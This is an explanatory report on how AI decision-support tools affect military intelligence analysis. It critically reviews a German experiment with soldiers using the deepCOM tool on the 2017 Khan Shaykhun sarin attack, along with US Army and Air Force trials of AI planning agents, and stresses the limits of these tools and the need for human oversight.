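# AI decision support in military intelligence analysis: what it improves and where human oversight is still needed

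## What do intelligence analysts do, and where does AI come in?

Intelligence analysts turn collected reports into judgements about what has happened or will happen. They give these judgements to whoever must make a decision. In an armed force, this is usually a commander. AI decision support is software that finds information, condenses it or makes recommendations, while a person makes the judgement or the decision. Decision support is older than the current wave of AI. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) recount in *Stop Saying "AI"* that early systems of the 1970s relied on intricate decision trees, whereas developers now train such systems on large volumes of data.

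Armed forces want this software because they collect more than their analysts can read. US defence officials told a conference in 2026 that their ability to gather data was outgrowing their ability to turn it into usable intelligence, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site. The software may speed up analysis without improving analysts' judgement. *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such software on judgement in an experiment with German soldiers.

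### One question on its way through the intelligence cycle

The intelligence cycle is the standard description of how intelligence staff answer a commander's question. Nitzl and colleagues divide it into five stages: direction, collection, processing, analysis and dissemination. A 2010s draft of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* has four, because NATO treats analysis as part of processing. In practice the stages overlap, and staff may pass on urgent material unprocessed if they attach a warning.

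In an invented case, rockets hit a fuel depot behind a multinational brigade, and the brigade's commander asks who fired them. The suspects are a local militia and the army of a neighbouring state.

During **direction**, the commander and the intelligence staff write down what they need to know. NATO calls the top question a priority intelligence requirement, and the staff breaks it down into questions specific enough for a collector to act on. "Who fired the rockets?" becomes "Which armed groups within range own rockets of this calibre?" and then "Did a truck leave the quarry between two and four in the morning?" Software can help the staff record and share these questions, but the commander is responsible for choosing them.

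**Collection.** Material comes in from informants, imagery, intercepted signals and open sources such as news sites and social media. In the depot case, the staff receives drone video of the hills, one intercepted phone call, two informants' accounts and several hundred posts. AI can already help at this stage by steering the sensors. ExecutiveGov reported that Lt. Gen. Max Pearson, the US Air Force's deputy chief of staff for intelligence, described experiments with automated target tracking and with predictive tasking of sensors from live data.

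**Processing.** Someone has to translate the phone call, put the informants' accounts into a standard format and go through the video. Three kinds of AI tool do part of this work:

- Image recognition marks objects such as weapons, tanks or aircraft in a video or satellite picture. In the depot case it might draw a box around a truck and label it a rocket launcher.
- Speech and translation software sorts intercepted calls. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has a programme that identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, according to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet.
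- Named entity recognition labels the times, places, organisations and people in a text, and can plot the places on a map. Nitzl and colleagues found that it works largely correctly but sometimes puts rare names in the wrong class.

An evaluator also gives each report two ratings, a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the content. A probably true report from a usually reliable source is rated B2. NATO wants the evaluator to keep the two ratings independent, so that a source's good reputation does not make an unlikely report seem more credible.

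**Analysis.** At this stage, the analyst fits the pieces together and can use tools built on large language models. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that answers questions and writes summaries by predicting likely words. One use is search by meaning. According to Nitzl and colleagues, a conventional search of a military text database counts words. The analyst reduces the question to "rocket" and "depot" and gets every text in which those words are frequent, even if the text is irrelevant. With search by meaning, the analyst enters the whole question. The tool can match different spellings of the same Arabic place name, and it returns an answer with references to the source texts. The references matter because an LLM can produce convincing false statements, known as hallucinations.

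Automatic summaries help analysts decide which reports to read in full. The German tool shortened each report to between a third and a half of its length by reducing every paragraph to one sentence. When its developers tried other settings, the summaries included too much information from the model's training data. This is a serious fault because a summary of an informant's account should contain only what the informant reported. LLM assistants combine summarising with other functions. According to The Cipher Brief, the CIA's OSIRIS platform summarises open-source material and lets analysts ask questions about it through a chatbot.

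Target recommendation is a borderline case of intelligence analysis. The software proposes a person, vehicle or building for attack, so a mistake can lead to a strike rather than just a flawed report. Wood and colleagues discuss it separately from intelligence processing and argue that criticism of one type of system does not always apply to another. Likewise, good results in searching news articles provide little evidence that a program can nominate targets well.

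**Dissemination.** The commander receives a written report or a briefing, and usually has a new question. LLMs can draft the text. They may also let commanders ask their questions directly. The Cipher Brief describes a scenario in which a commander asks an AI system for an updated threat picture half an hour before a meeting. If that becomes normal, fewer analysts will work on the raw reports before the commander makes a decision.

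### Four ways in which information can be uncertain

The commander's question would be easy if the reports were complete and honest. They rarely are, and it helps to keep four problems apart.

Information is *incomplete* when a piece is missing. The drone arrived forty minutes after the launch, so no sensor recorded the crew. Information is *ambiguous* when it fits more than one explanation. The video shows a truck with long tubes that could be rockets or drilling pipe. Information is *contradictory* when reports cannot all be true. One informant places the militia's only rocket crew at the quarry that night, while the other places it across the river. Information is *deceptive* when an opponent has shaped it to mislead, for example by leaving militia badges at the launch site. NATO calls the intelligence community a primary target for hostile deception.

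Each of these problems needs a different remedy. More collection can fill a gap, but ten more blurred pictures of the truck won't resolve an ambiguity. For that, the analyst needs evidence that would be expected under one explanation but not the other. When reports contradict each other, the analyst has to go back to the sources and ask who was in a position to know. In cases of deception, collecting more material can make things worse, because a planted story may turn up in many places.

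Circular reporting, in which several reports look independent but come from one source, can cause the same error without an enemy's involvement. For example, three headquarters pass on the same informant's account, and the analyst counts three witnesses. Nitzl and colleagues note that AI can check a claim by comparing sources, and that agreement between them adds credibility. This holds only if the sources are independent, and a tool that counts matching reports without tracing their origin will treat repetition as confirmation.

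The question of who fired a set of rockets has an answer, even if analysts don't know it, but the question of whether the same people will fire again next week may not yet have one. Sherman Kent made this distinction in the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability* when he discussed an old estimate of a possible attack on Yugoslavia. He separated things that were knowable but poorly known from things nobody could know, such as a decision the Soviet leaders themselves might not yet have made. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly says that no AI decision support system can remove the uncertainty from a question such as what the enemy will do.

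### Why analysts rate probability and confidence separately

Since certainty is rare, analysts state how likely a judgement is to be true. Words alone do this badly, because one analyst's "probable" is another's "possible". NATO therefore ties five terms to ranges of probability:

| Term | Probability that the statement is true |
|---|---|
| Highly likely | More than 90% |
| Likely | 60–90% |
| Even chance | 40–60% |
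| Unlikely | 10–40% |
| Highly unlikely | Less than 10% |

(The middle bands share their end points, so a judgement of exactly 60% could go by either of two names.)

Analytic confidence is a second rating. It expresses how far the analyst trusts the estimate, given the quality of the sources, and NATO uses three levels:

| Confidence | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| High | Good information from several kinds of collection; a clear judgement is possible |
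| Moderate | Evidence open to several interpretations, or plausible but uncorroborated |
| Low | Fragments, or sources of doubtful reliability |

Suppose one analyst writes "likely the militia" after a single call from an untested informant, and another writes the same words after comparing a radar track, an intercept and rocket fragments. A commander who sees only "likely" cannot tell the two assessments apart, even though the next report could easily overturn the first one. The commander may prefer to wait for another drone flight if confidence is low, but has less to gain from waiting if it is high.

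NATO's three levels describe the evidence, but Nitzl and colleagues used the same levels to ask participants how confident they were in their own judgements. A fluent answer from an AI tool might make an analyst feel more confident even though the evidence is no stronger.

### Trusting the machine too much, or too little

Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, such as accepting the label "rocket launcher" when the video shows drilling pipe. It also means missing something because the machine did not flag it, such as a real launcher that the software drew no box around. CSET lists automation bias among the human weaknesses that AI output may affect, especially under stress. It also warns that LLMs can fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept a wrong recommendation.

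Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which a person rejects a machine's advice even though it is right or more reliable than the alternative. For example, an analyst who remembers that the software mislabeled a tractor as a tank last week might now ignore a correct match.

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This cannot be measured by the acceptance rate alone. If a tool is right nine times in ten, an analyst who accepts everything will also be right nine times in ten, but will catch none of the tool's errors. A fair test has to count both how often people accept good advice and how often they reject bad advice.

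Human oversight means that a person checks AI output and has the time, information and authority to change or reject it. An officer who has the authority to reject a proposed target, but only ten seconds to decide and no access to the video, lacks the time and information that oversight requires.

### What "better analysis" can mean

People who report that AI improves analysis may have any of four things in mind.

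*Accuracy*, the share of judgements that turn out to be true, is the simplest measure. It is often impossible to calculate because nobody ever establishes what happened, such as who fired the rockets. Researchers then use *agreement with experts* instead. Nitzl and colleagues had experienced military analysts answer the same questions without a time limit and used their answers as an expert benchmark. This is a sensible substitute, but if the experts share a mistake, a tool that leads beginners to repeat it will score better, and beginners who answer correctly will lose points.

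*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the statements prove true. If an analyst is well calibrated, about seven in ten of the statements she gives a 70% probability should be true. A more accurate analyst can be less well calibrated. For example, an analyst who gives 90% to each of ten statements, eight of which prove true, is usually right but overconfident. A colleague who gives 60% to each of ten statements and is right about six is perfectly calibrated, though less accurate. An AI tool could therefore raise the number of correct answers and still leave commanders worse informed about the risk of error, if its users' certainty grew faster than their accuracy.

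*Speed* is the easiest benefit to measure and the one most often claimed. Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said in November 2026 that an AI agent had cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. That figure doesn't measure whether the reports were right. A faster step also doesn't always lead to a faster answer. The Cipher Brief points out that an analyst may get machine-made correlations in seconds, then wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate or for someone to validate the sources.

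When a deadline is fixed, an analyst who finds the relevant reports sooner has more time to weigh them, which can improve the analysis. Faster work can also lower quality if the staff takes on more questions instead.

### How widely staffs use these tools in late 2026

The clearest US figures concern the Maven Smart System, a government-owned platform developed by Palantir that combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, reported that a licence effective 1 October 2026 extended access across the Marine Corps. Until then, only certain commands could use it, and only on a secret-level network. Before a training summit in August, the Corps said that about 5,500 Marines had used Maven in the previous month, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.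 Defence officials said the system handles about 6 million pages of text a day for intelligence and operations combined.

General-purpose assistants have spread much further. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's hub for generative AI, has been open since December 2025 and had more than 2 million users in one week, according to a September figure from a senior Pentagon official (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Its users include clerks and mechanics as well as analysts, so the figure doesn't measure use in intelligence work. Newer official figures may be listed under "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI under a presidential order of September 2026. The Pentagon office that supports Maven has since become the Super Intelligence Office (ExecutiveGov, *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*).

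Intelligence agencies publish their intentions for AI more readily than figures. The NSA's cybersecurity chief said in September that AI will make tasks that take days or weeks go "much faster", according to *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects AI to become an everyday "co-worker" for analysts within a few years, and said they were still experimenting with how to validate and cite its output, according to The Cipher Brief.

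Access to AI is also more widespread than its use. ExecutiveGov reported that Ryckman, a deputy director at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spoke of valuable intelligence stuck in systems that do not connect. In November, Myers (2026) wrote in *The Army wants its units to use more data* that many Army units were not built for the task. Mitchell (2026) wrote in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* that some early results had fallen short of the hype. Even less public information is available about allied staffs. Terrill mentions that allies also use Maven, but the official US figures do not count their analysts.

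## Did an AI tool improve assessments in a controlled experiment with soldiers?

In the experiment by Nitzl and colleagues, soldiers with an AI tool scored 59% more points than soldiers with a keyword search after 25 minutes on the same intelligence questions. The gain was clearest on short factual questions, and Nitzl and colleagues conclude that such tools help less as information becomes more complex and ambiguous. That may be true, but the experiment was too small to show it, and other features of the design could have produced the same pattern.

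### A gas attack, fifty articles and half an hour

On 4 April 2017 the nerve agent sarin killed at least 86 people and injured several hundred in Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town in north-western Syria. The US, British, French and German governments said the Syrian air force had dropped the gas. Syria, Russia and Iran said Syrian aircraft had hit a rebel gas store or factory with conventional bombs. Three days later the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at Syria's Al Shayrat air base, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

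The experiment's scenario was set on 7 April. Participants took the role of analysts for a military leader who had to decide how to proceed and wanted a written briefing. Their only evidence was 50 news articles. About a third dealt directly with the attack, another third mentioned it in passing (in stock market news, for example), and the rest had nothing to do with it. An earlier draft by Nitzl and colleagues lists sources including the *New York Times*, Russian and Iranian state news agencies, a piece on food bikes in Berlin and an item from a German satirical site. Every article contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", so searching for those terms would not have separated the useful articles from the useless ones.

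Thirty soldiers from a master's programme in intelligence and security studies volunteered, and the researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. They excluded one person for technical reasons, which left 14 soldiers with AI and 15 without. All were on active duty and aged 20 to 33, but they were students rather than experienced analysts.

The AI group used deepCOM, a system built to try out the technology. It offered search by meaning, automatic summaries, and labels for times, places, organisations and people. The control group worked in the same browser window but had keyword search instead of search by meaning, the first words of each paragraph instead of summaries, and no labels. This comparison was realistic because military analysts usually have only keyword search for their secure text databases.

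Participants worked against a visible timer. They first had 25 minutes to answer 21 questions, or about 70 seconds each, in their own words and with at least one source cited per answer. They then had five minutes to assess 19 ready-made statements, such as "The chemical gas released is exclusively sarin", or less than 16 seconds each. Using NATO's scales, they rated the probability that each statement was true and their confidence in that judgement. The tool was still available, but there was little time to look anything up, so most ratings probably relied on what participants remembered from the first part.

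Seven military analysts, who had been soldiers for 21.5 years on average, supplied the expert benchmark. They did the same task without AI or a time limit, and took 3 hours and 49 minutes on average. The researchers turned their answers into a marking scheme with one to three points per question.

### The AI group found more of the facts

The table shows the average points in each block of questions. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the tool had made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when that probability is below 0.05.

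| Questions about | Type, according to the paper | With AI | Without AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place and time of the attack, control of the area | Short factual | 3.6 | 2.5 | 0.002 |
| Casualties and damage | Short factual | 3.6 | 2.1 | below 0.001 |
| Whom Germany, the US and Russia blamed | Longer factual | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.061 |
| Target, participants and weapons of the US strike | Longer factual | 3.2 | 1.4 | 0.053 |
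| Signs of a gas release, substances used | Argumentative | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.365 |
| How each side said the gas got out | Argumentative | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.219 |
| German, Syrian and Russian reactions to the strike | Argumentative | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.378 |
| **All questions** | | **18.2** | **11.5** | **0.007** |

The evidence for an overall gain is convincing for an experiment of this size, but the published averages and spreads are compatible with a true gain of anywhere between about 2 and 11.5 points. The effects are strongest for the two blocks of short factual questions, such as who controlled the area (insurgents) and how many people were injured (between 100 and 400). The results for the longer factual questions narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the paper calls them "weakly significant".

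The AI group was ahead on 20 of the 21 questions and matched the experts' full score on two. It was not ahead on the 19th question, which, going by the order of the questionnaire, is the one about Germany's reaction to the US strike.

The experiment tested the three functions together, so the results do not show which of them helped. Afterwards, the 14 AI users rated the summaries highest, at 4.2 out of 5, followed by the search at 3.4 and the labels at 3.1. Three users had wanted to use the labels to find relevant articles but gave up because of errors, such as people marked as places.

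The popular summaries could also leave out important details. In an example from Nitzl and colleagues, an article reports that an air strike on a small rebel-held town released an unidentified gas at about seven on Tuesday morning. The tool's summary includes the air strike, the town's name and the gas, but omits the time of the attack and the fact that rebels held the town. The questionnaire asked about both. Such a summary helps a reader decide whether to open the article, but someone who relied on it alone would have missed two answers.

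### Probability ratings moved closer to the experts', but confidence did not change

In the second part, the researchers measured how far each participant's ratings were from the experts' average, so lower figures are better. The figures are in standard deviations of each item (a measure of how widely ratings spread), not steps on NATO's scale.

| Statements about | With AI | Without AI | p-value |
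|---|---|---|---|
| Which gas it was | 0.66 | 1.05 | 0.018 |
| Whose account of the release is correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.599 |
| Damage from the US strike | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.528 |
| What the US intended with the strike | 0.64 | 1.11 | 0.001 |
| How Syria would react | 1.14 | 1.30 | 0.548 |
| How Russia would react | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.925 |
| **All statements** | **0.85** | **1.04** | **0.047** |

The tool may well have brought the soldiers' estimates closer to the experts', but the evidence is much weaker than for the factual questions. The p-value for the overall result is 0.047, just under the 0.05 threshold, and it comes from a likelihood ratio test, which relies on an approximation that works best with larger samples. An ordinary t-test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.06.

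DeepCOM did not propose any probabilities, so if it improved the ratings, it did so indirectly, by helping soldiers read more of the relevant material. Nitzl and colleagues attribute the result on US intentions to the control group having read fewer articles and knowing less about the background to the strike.

The groups did not differ significantly in analytic confidence. The researchers had expected the AI group, which had answered better, to be more confident. They suspect the time limit made both groups feel they had missed something. The experts, who had no time limit, averaged 2.38 on the three-point scale, against 2.02 for the participants.

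If both groups were equally confident, that would ease the worry that a fluent tool creates false certainty. But the published comparison is indirect, because it shows how far each group's confidence ratings were from the experts' and gives the average rating only for both groups combined. The experiment also can't show whether anyone's confidence was justified, which would require checking each person's assessments against the truth.

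### The AI search got both trick questions wrong

Two of the 21 questions had no positive answer in the articles. One asked which other nations took part in the US air strike, and the right answer was "none". The other asked what pointed to a conventional explosion without a release of gas, and "nothing" was a correct answer. The AI search got both wrong because it always found some passage that might fit the question.

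For a commander, a briefing that wrongly names a country as a participant in a strike could be worse than one that leaves out the participants. The error may influence a decision, whereas the omission prompts the commander to ask who took part.

The article does not report how many soldiers copied the tool's wrong answers, a count that would have measured automation bias directly. The item results appear to follow the order of the questionnaire. If they do, the AI group still did better than the control group on both trick questions. Some AI users may have opened the cited article and seen that it did not support the answer. Many in the control group may also never have reached the question about other nations, which came 17th.

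### Does AI really help less with complex questions?

According to Nitzl and colleagues, the AI functions help less as the information becomes more complex and ambiguous. They base this on the first table, where gains were significant for the short factual questions but not for the argumentative ones. There are several reasons to doubt this inference.

The groups had only 14 and 15 people, so the true difference would have to be at least about 1.1 standard deviations for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A gain of that size would put the average AI user ahead of about 86% of the control group. If the true gain were half a standard deviation, which would still be useful, the test would miss it about three times out of four. An 80% chance of detecting that smaller gain would require about 64 people per group.

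On the questions about how each side explained the release, the control group averaged one point and the AI group scored 0.7 points more. The difference was not significant, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 1.9. That range is too wide to show that the tool had no benefit.

A significant gain on one type of question and a non-significant gain on another also do not show that the gains differ. The AI group was ahead by 0.74 points (p = 0.061) on the questions about whom each government blamed, and by 0.71 points (p = 0.219) on those about how the gas got out. These gains are nearly identical, and the p-values differ mainly because individual scores varied more in the second case. To support the claim about complexity, the researchers needed to test whether the gain changed with the type of question, and the article reports no such test.

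The AI group's gain does not fall steadily across question types either. Its average scores, added up by type, were 55% higher than the control group's on short factual questions, 91% higher on longer factual ones and 40% higher on argumentative ones. The gain on argumentative questions is the smallest, but it makes up about a quarter of the total gain.

The article also doesn't mention any correction for multiple tests. The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely it is that one of them looks significant by chance. A simple, strict correction is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it from 0.05 to about 0.007 for the seven blocks in the first part. Both results for short factual questions remain significant at that threshold. In the second part, which has six blocks, the result on US intentions remains significant after the correction, but the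 one on the type of gas does not.

The labels for the question types are also loose. The researchers grouped the blocks by how significant the results were and then looked for what the questions in each group had in common, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the pattern. The labels only partly fit the full list of questions in the draft by Nitzl and colleagues. The "argumentative" blocks include the question of which chemical substances had reportedly been used, which a soldier could answer in one word. They also include questions about how governments explained the release or reacted to the strike. These need longer answers, but the soldier mostly has to report what someone said. The supposedly simple blocks include a question about the victims' status under international law.

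Question order could produce part of the same pattern. Both groups' scores fell towards the end of the first part, which the paper attributes to the time limit. Two of the three blocks without a significant gain came late: the one on how the gas got out and the last one, on reactions to the strike. In both, the standard deviation was larger than the average score, which is typical when many people score nothing and a few score a lot. Some participants may have run out of time. The third block, on the signs of a gas release, came early, so the time limit is a poor explanation there. However, it contained one of the two trick questions, which may have reduced the benefit of the tool.

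Assessing the statements in the second part is more like weighing evidence. Two of them concerned whether the Western or the Russian and Syrian account of the attack was correct. The AI group was hardly closer to the experts than the control group was on these two, which required a judgement between contradictory reports. The statements about US intentions also required interpretation, because the strike could have been a show of force, a specific warning or an attempt to reduce Syria's ability to attack again. The AI group was much closer to the experts than the control group was on those statements. Nitzl and colleagues say that the second part does not support a conclusion about complexity.

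The experiment therefore supports the claim that the tool helped soldiers find facts quickly, which is narrower than the claim in the paper. It is unclear whether the tool helps with harder questions, because the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit and did not isolate the effect of difficulty. A better test would define easy and hard questions in advance, ask them in random order and include several times as many people.

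### Agreement with experts is not the same as being right

The researchers treated the experts' answers as "ground truth", the standard for what counted as correct. This works well for a question such as who controlled the town, because a careful reader with enough time will find the answer in the articles. But a soldier who found a correct detail that the experts had missed would have got no credit for it. The researchers acknowledge that the AI group may have outdone the experts on some questions in ways the experiment could not measure.

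The probability ratings are harder to interpret. The experts had read the same 50 articles from the first days after the attack and could not know who had released the gas. Ratings close to theirs therefore show a similar judgment of the press reports.

Later investigations allow a partial check. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) concluded in June 2017 that a large number of people had been exposed to sarin or a sarin-like substance. Its report on the attack noted that even the Syrian government's position did not dispute the use of such a substance (OPCW, 2017). In October 2017, a joint OPCW and United Nations inquiry into who was responsible said it was "confident that the Syrian Arab Republic is responsible for the release of sarin" (quoted in Human Rights Watch, *Syria Chemical Findings Demand Accountability*, 2017).

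The experts' view of the type of gas matches these findings. They almost unanimously thought it "highly unlikely" that the gas was something other than sarin, chlorine or a mixture of the two. Most of the AI group agreed, while the control group's average was "unlikely". The same comparison can't be made for responsibility, because the article doesn't give the experts' ratings of the two rival accounts, only how far the participants' ratings were from them.

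The inquiry had far more evidence than the experts did. According to the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017), which covers this attack and one other, investigators interviewed more than 30 victims and witnesses. Forensic institutes examined more than 250 videos and photographs, and specialists analysed satellite images and the chemistry of the sarin. The investigators also checked for circular reporting. They did not visit Khan Shaykhun, where fighting continued and someone had filled the crater with concrete.

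Their conclusion is not a criminal verdict either. Syria's new authorities have arrested a former colonel on suspicion of supervising the production of sarin bombs, according to The Media Line's *Syria Arrests Former Officer Accused of Overseeing Production of Sarin Bombs*. In November, Abdulghany (2026, *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use*) urged prosecutors to bring such charges only if they can identify a specific incident and evidence. Intelligence analysts have to work with less proof than a court does, and usually less than a six-month inquiry does.

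Researchers could still measure the accuracy of some ratings by comparing them with what happened. Seven of the 19 statements were predictions, such as that Syria would admit some responsibility under international pressure, or that Russia would attack US allies in the region. However, seven connected predictions about one crisis are too few to judge anyone's calibration.

### Thirty minutes against almost four hours does not measure time saved

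The two working times differ greatly, and in their earlier draft Nitzl and colleagues inferred that AI had brought "a massive time saving". In the published version they say more cautiously that AI can be assumed to lead to time savings, but even this does not follow from the comparison.

Comparing the participants with the experts does not show that AI saved time. The participants had a 30-minute limit, while the experts could read until they were satisfied. The control group, which used keyword search, also took 30 minutes, so by this comparison keyword search saved just as much time as AI. Most of the soldiers' answers also fell short of the experts'.

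The experiment measured how much people achieved in a fixed time, which is useful for a staff with a fixed deadline. To measure time saved, researchers would have to let both groups work until they reached the same quality and then compare how long each took. The AI users gave an average rating of 3.9 out of 5 to the idea that the tool could speed up analysis, but they had not done the task without it and so had nothing to compare it with.

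### The tool's maker and the paper's authors

One of the four authors, Sascha Krstanovic, works at Aleph Alpha, an AI company in Heidelberg. The earlier draft by Nitzl and colleagues states that Aleph Alpha developed deepCOM. The published article gives Krstanovic's affiliation but describes deepCOM only as "proprietary" and does not name its developer. It also declares that the authors had no commercial or financial relationships that could be seen as a conflict of interest.

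That declaration is hard to reconcile with the draft, because one author's employer built the product under test. The connection does not invalidate the results. The other three authors work at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, and the paper discloses the failed trick questions and the faulty labels. But scorers had to judge how many points each free-text answer deserved, and the article does not mention whether they knew which group an answer came from. Hiding this from them would have been a simple way to help prevent them from favouring the tool, even unintentionally. An independent team should repeat the experiment before an armed force bases a purchase on it.

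### How systems in late 2026 differ from deepCOM

The experiment predates the December 2024 draft, so deepCOM is at least two years behind the newest systems. It answered one question at a time from a small collection of texts, and it summarized articles individually. Nitzl and colleagues described summarizing several documents together as a next step and expected AI to combine text with other material, such as images.

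Much of this is now available. Current language models can compare many long documents in one request, and AI agents can run a series of searches and draft a report from the results. The Maven system already combines text with imagery. It handles millions of pages a day, a volume at which a keyword search would probably fall further behind than it did with 50 articles. Development also continues in Germany, where the defence company HENSOLDT has a tool that lets users question military data in everyday language. *AI-driven situational intelligence in military context* describes the tool, which the company says is still in the demonstration phase.

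A newer model might get the two trick questions right, and it might close some of the gap on longer answers, but the experiment can't settle either point. We can also learn little from it about a tool that writes the whole assessment, including the probability. The soldiers got short answers and references from deepCOM and had to form their own judgement. An analyst who receives a finished argument has to find out what is wrong with it instead, and 70 seconds per question would leave little time for that.

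## Do the gains appear in other trials and in operations?

US military trials in 2025 and 2026 found that staff work went several times faster with AI. The evidence about quality is weaker. Most of these trials tested planning rather than intelligence analysis, and nearly all the figures come from the people who ran the trials. None of the published accounts describes random assignment to groups, which was the main strength of the German experiment.

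### Two students with AI agents against fourteen without

Before a US Army staff makes a plan, it carries out a mission analysis to work out what the order from above requires, which forces are available and what could go wrong. Intelligence officers contribute an analysis of the terrain and the enemy. Weist and Kepley (2026), in *Enhancing Mission Analysis*, report on a trial of this process at the Army's Command and General Staff College. Fourteen students who worked in the usual way, with minimal AI support, took about five hours. Two others, who used AI agents on Palantir's Vantage platform, took two hours.

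Weist and Kepley divided the work among four agents. One read the scenario, the Army's doctrine manuals and the commander's guidance, and drafted estimates for each branch of the staff. Another prepared the intelligence analysis. A third merged the results into a timeline, a problem statement and a mission statement. The last made the slides from what the other agents had written, without seeing the original scenario, so it could not fill in anything they had left out. The finished briefing lacked some elements, such as a risk assessment. The pair attributed these omissions to gaps in the instructions.

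The time figures are rough. The larger team's published hours (4.5 for analysis, 0.5 for slides and 0.5 for rehearsal) add up to 5.5 rather than 5, and the smaller team's two hours include no rehearsal. The difference in total working hours is far bigger, about 70 against 4 if everyone worked throughout, but two people also need less time to coordinate than fourteen. Two students without AI might also have finished in under five hours, perhaps with a worse briefing, but the trial had no such team. Because there was only one team on each side, the students' own abilities could also explain part of the gap.

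The quality ratings are harder to use. A rating of 100% meant an exact match with the fourteen students' product. The AI briefing scored 60% overall, and 90% without the slides that depended on graphics. If the overall rating is a simple average, the excluded slides made up at least a third of the briefing. The intelligence products scored only 30% with graphics included, because the agents could describe obstacles and enemy positions in words but could not draw the maps. The agents ran on the equivalent of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and a newer system might well be able to draw the maps.

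This scale measures resemblance to the other team's work, a weaker standard than the experienced analysts the German researchers used. Weist and Kepley thought the AI's problem and mission statements were clearer than the students' versions, but such improvements should lower the score because they depart from the original. Weist and Kepley don't name the raters. Weist is an instructor at the college, and Kepley is a student there.

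The trial is also weak evidence about difficult intelligence questions. The intelligence agent worked from doctrine, the order and its intelligence annex, so it started with a finished summary of the enemy situation. It had to reorganise that material but never had to choose between two informants. Weist and Kepley respond to worries about automation bias by citing human review, but they did not test whether a reviewer would catch a mistake in the agents' polished prose.

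### The Air Force's accounts of its AI plans conflict

Since 2025 the US Air Force has held two-week trials in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Companies and a military software team build planning tools, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, test them. The Air Force says AI made planning seven times as fast in the first trial, with no more mistakes than people make (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025).

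In the second trial, in the summer of 2025, crews had to choose the best available weapon for a known target, so they did not do the intelligence work of finding and identifying it. The two official descriptions of the result are the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) and comments that Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the trials, made to reporters at a conference that September.

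| | Department of War | Maj. Gen. Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Less than 10 seconds | About 8 seconds, against 16 minutes for people |
| Number of plans | 30 times as many as people produced | 10, against 3 |
| Quality | "On par with human performance" | Not all plans were completely viable |

By Claude's numbers, the tools are 120 times faster for a set of plans, or 400 times faster per plan. Collins (2026) reports in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* that Col. John Ohlund, who directs the trials, has described recommendations as coming "16-fold faster". These figures may describe different tools or parts of the work, but it is unclear from the accounts what each one measures.

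The disagreement about quality matters more. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example of a plan that relied on an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. Anyone who had not checked the forecast could easily approve such a plan. Claude attributed such errors to the two-week schedule, which left developers no time to build in the necessary checks, and expected later versions to do better.

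Both accounts could be right, since software that produces many bad plans is still on a par with people if they do too. The next trial suggested that they do. The U.S. Department of War also mentions an algorithm whose share of valid recommendations would have risen from 70% to more than 90% after a single adjustment. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. A person who spent one minute checking each solution would need five hours per problem. The tools ranked their options, which helps if the bad ones are ranked low.

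In the third trial, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel had to put together whole plans of action, for instance to protect a drifting Navy ship or to move aircraft away from a damaged base. They typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 97% for the best AI tool. The AI systems could produce plans in under a minute, according to *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an article by the Air Force's own public affairs staff.

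This comparison favours the software, for reasons Ohlund gave in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training, kept them under pressure and provided about 20 pages of background beforehand. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had reworked every spreadsheet and narrative document so that its software could use them. Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that drawing up courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

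The 97% figure is also the score of the best entry. Henley gives no scores for the other tools, and one picked at random might have done much worse. Henley does not say how many plans the evaluators rated or whether they knew which ones came from a machine.

Claude had used weather to illustrate the tools' mistakes in the second trial. The simulation for the third trial could not fully include weather, so staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand. The 97% therefore doesn't show that developers had fixed weather-related errors.

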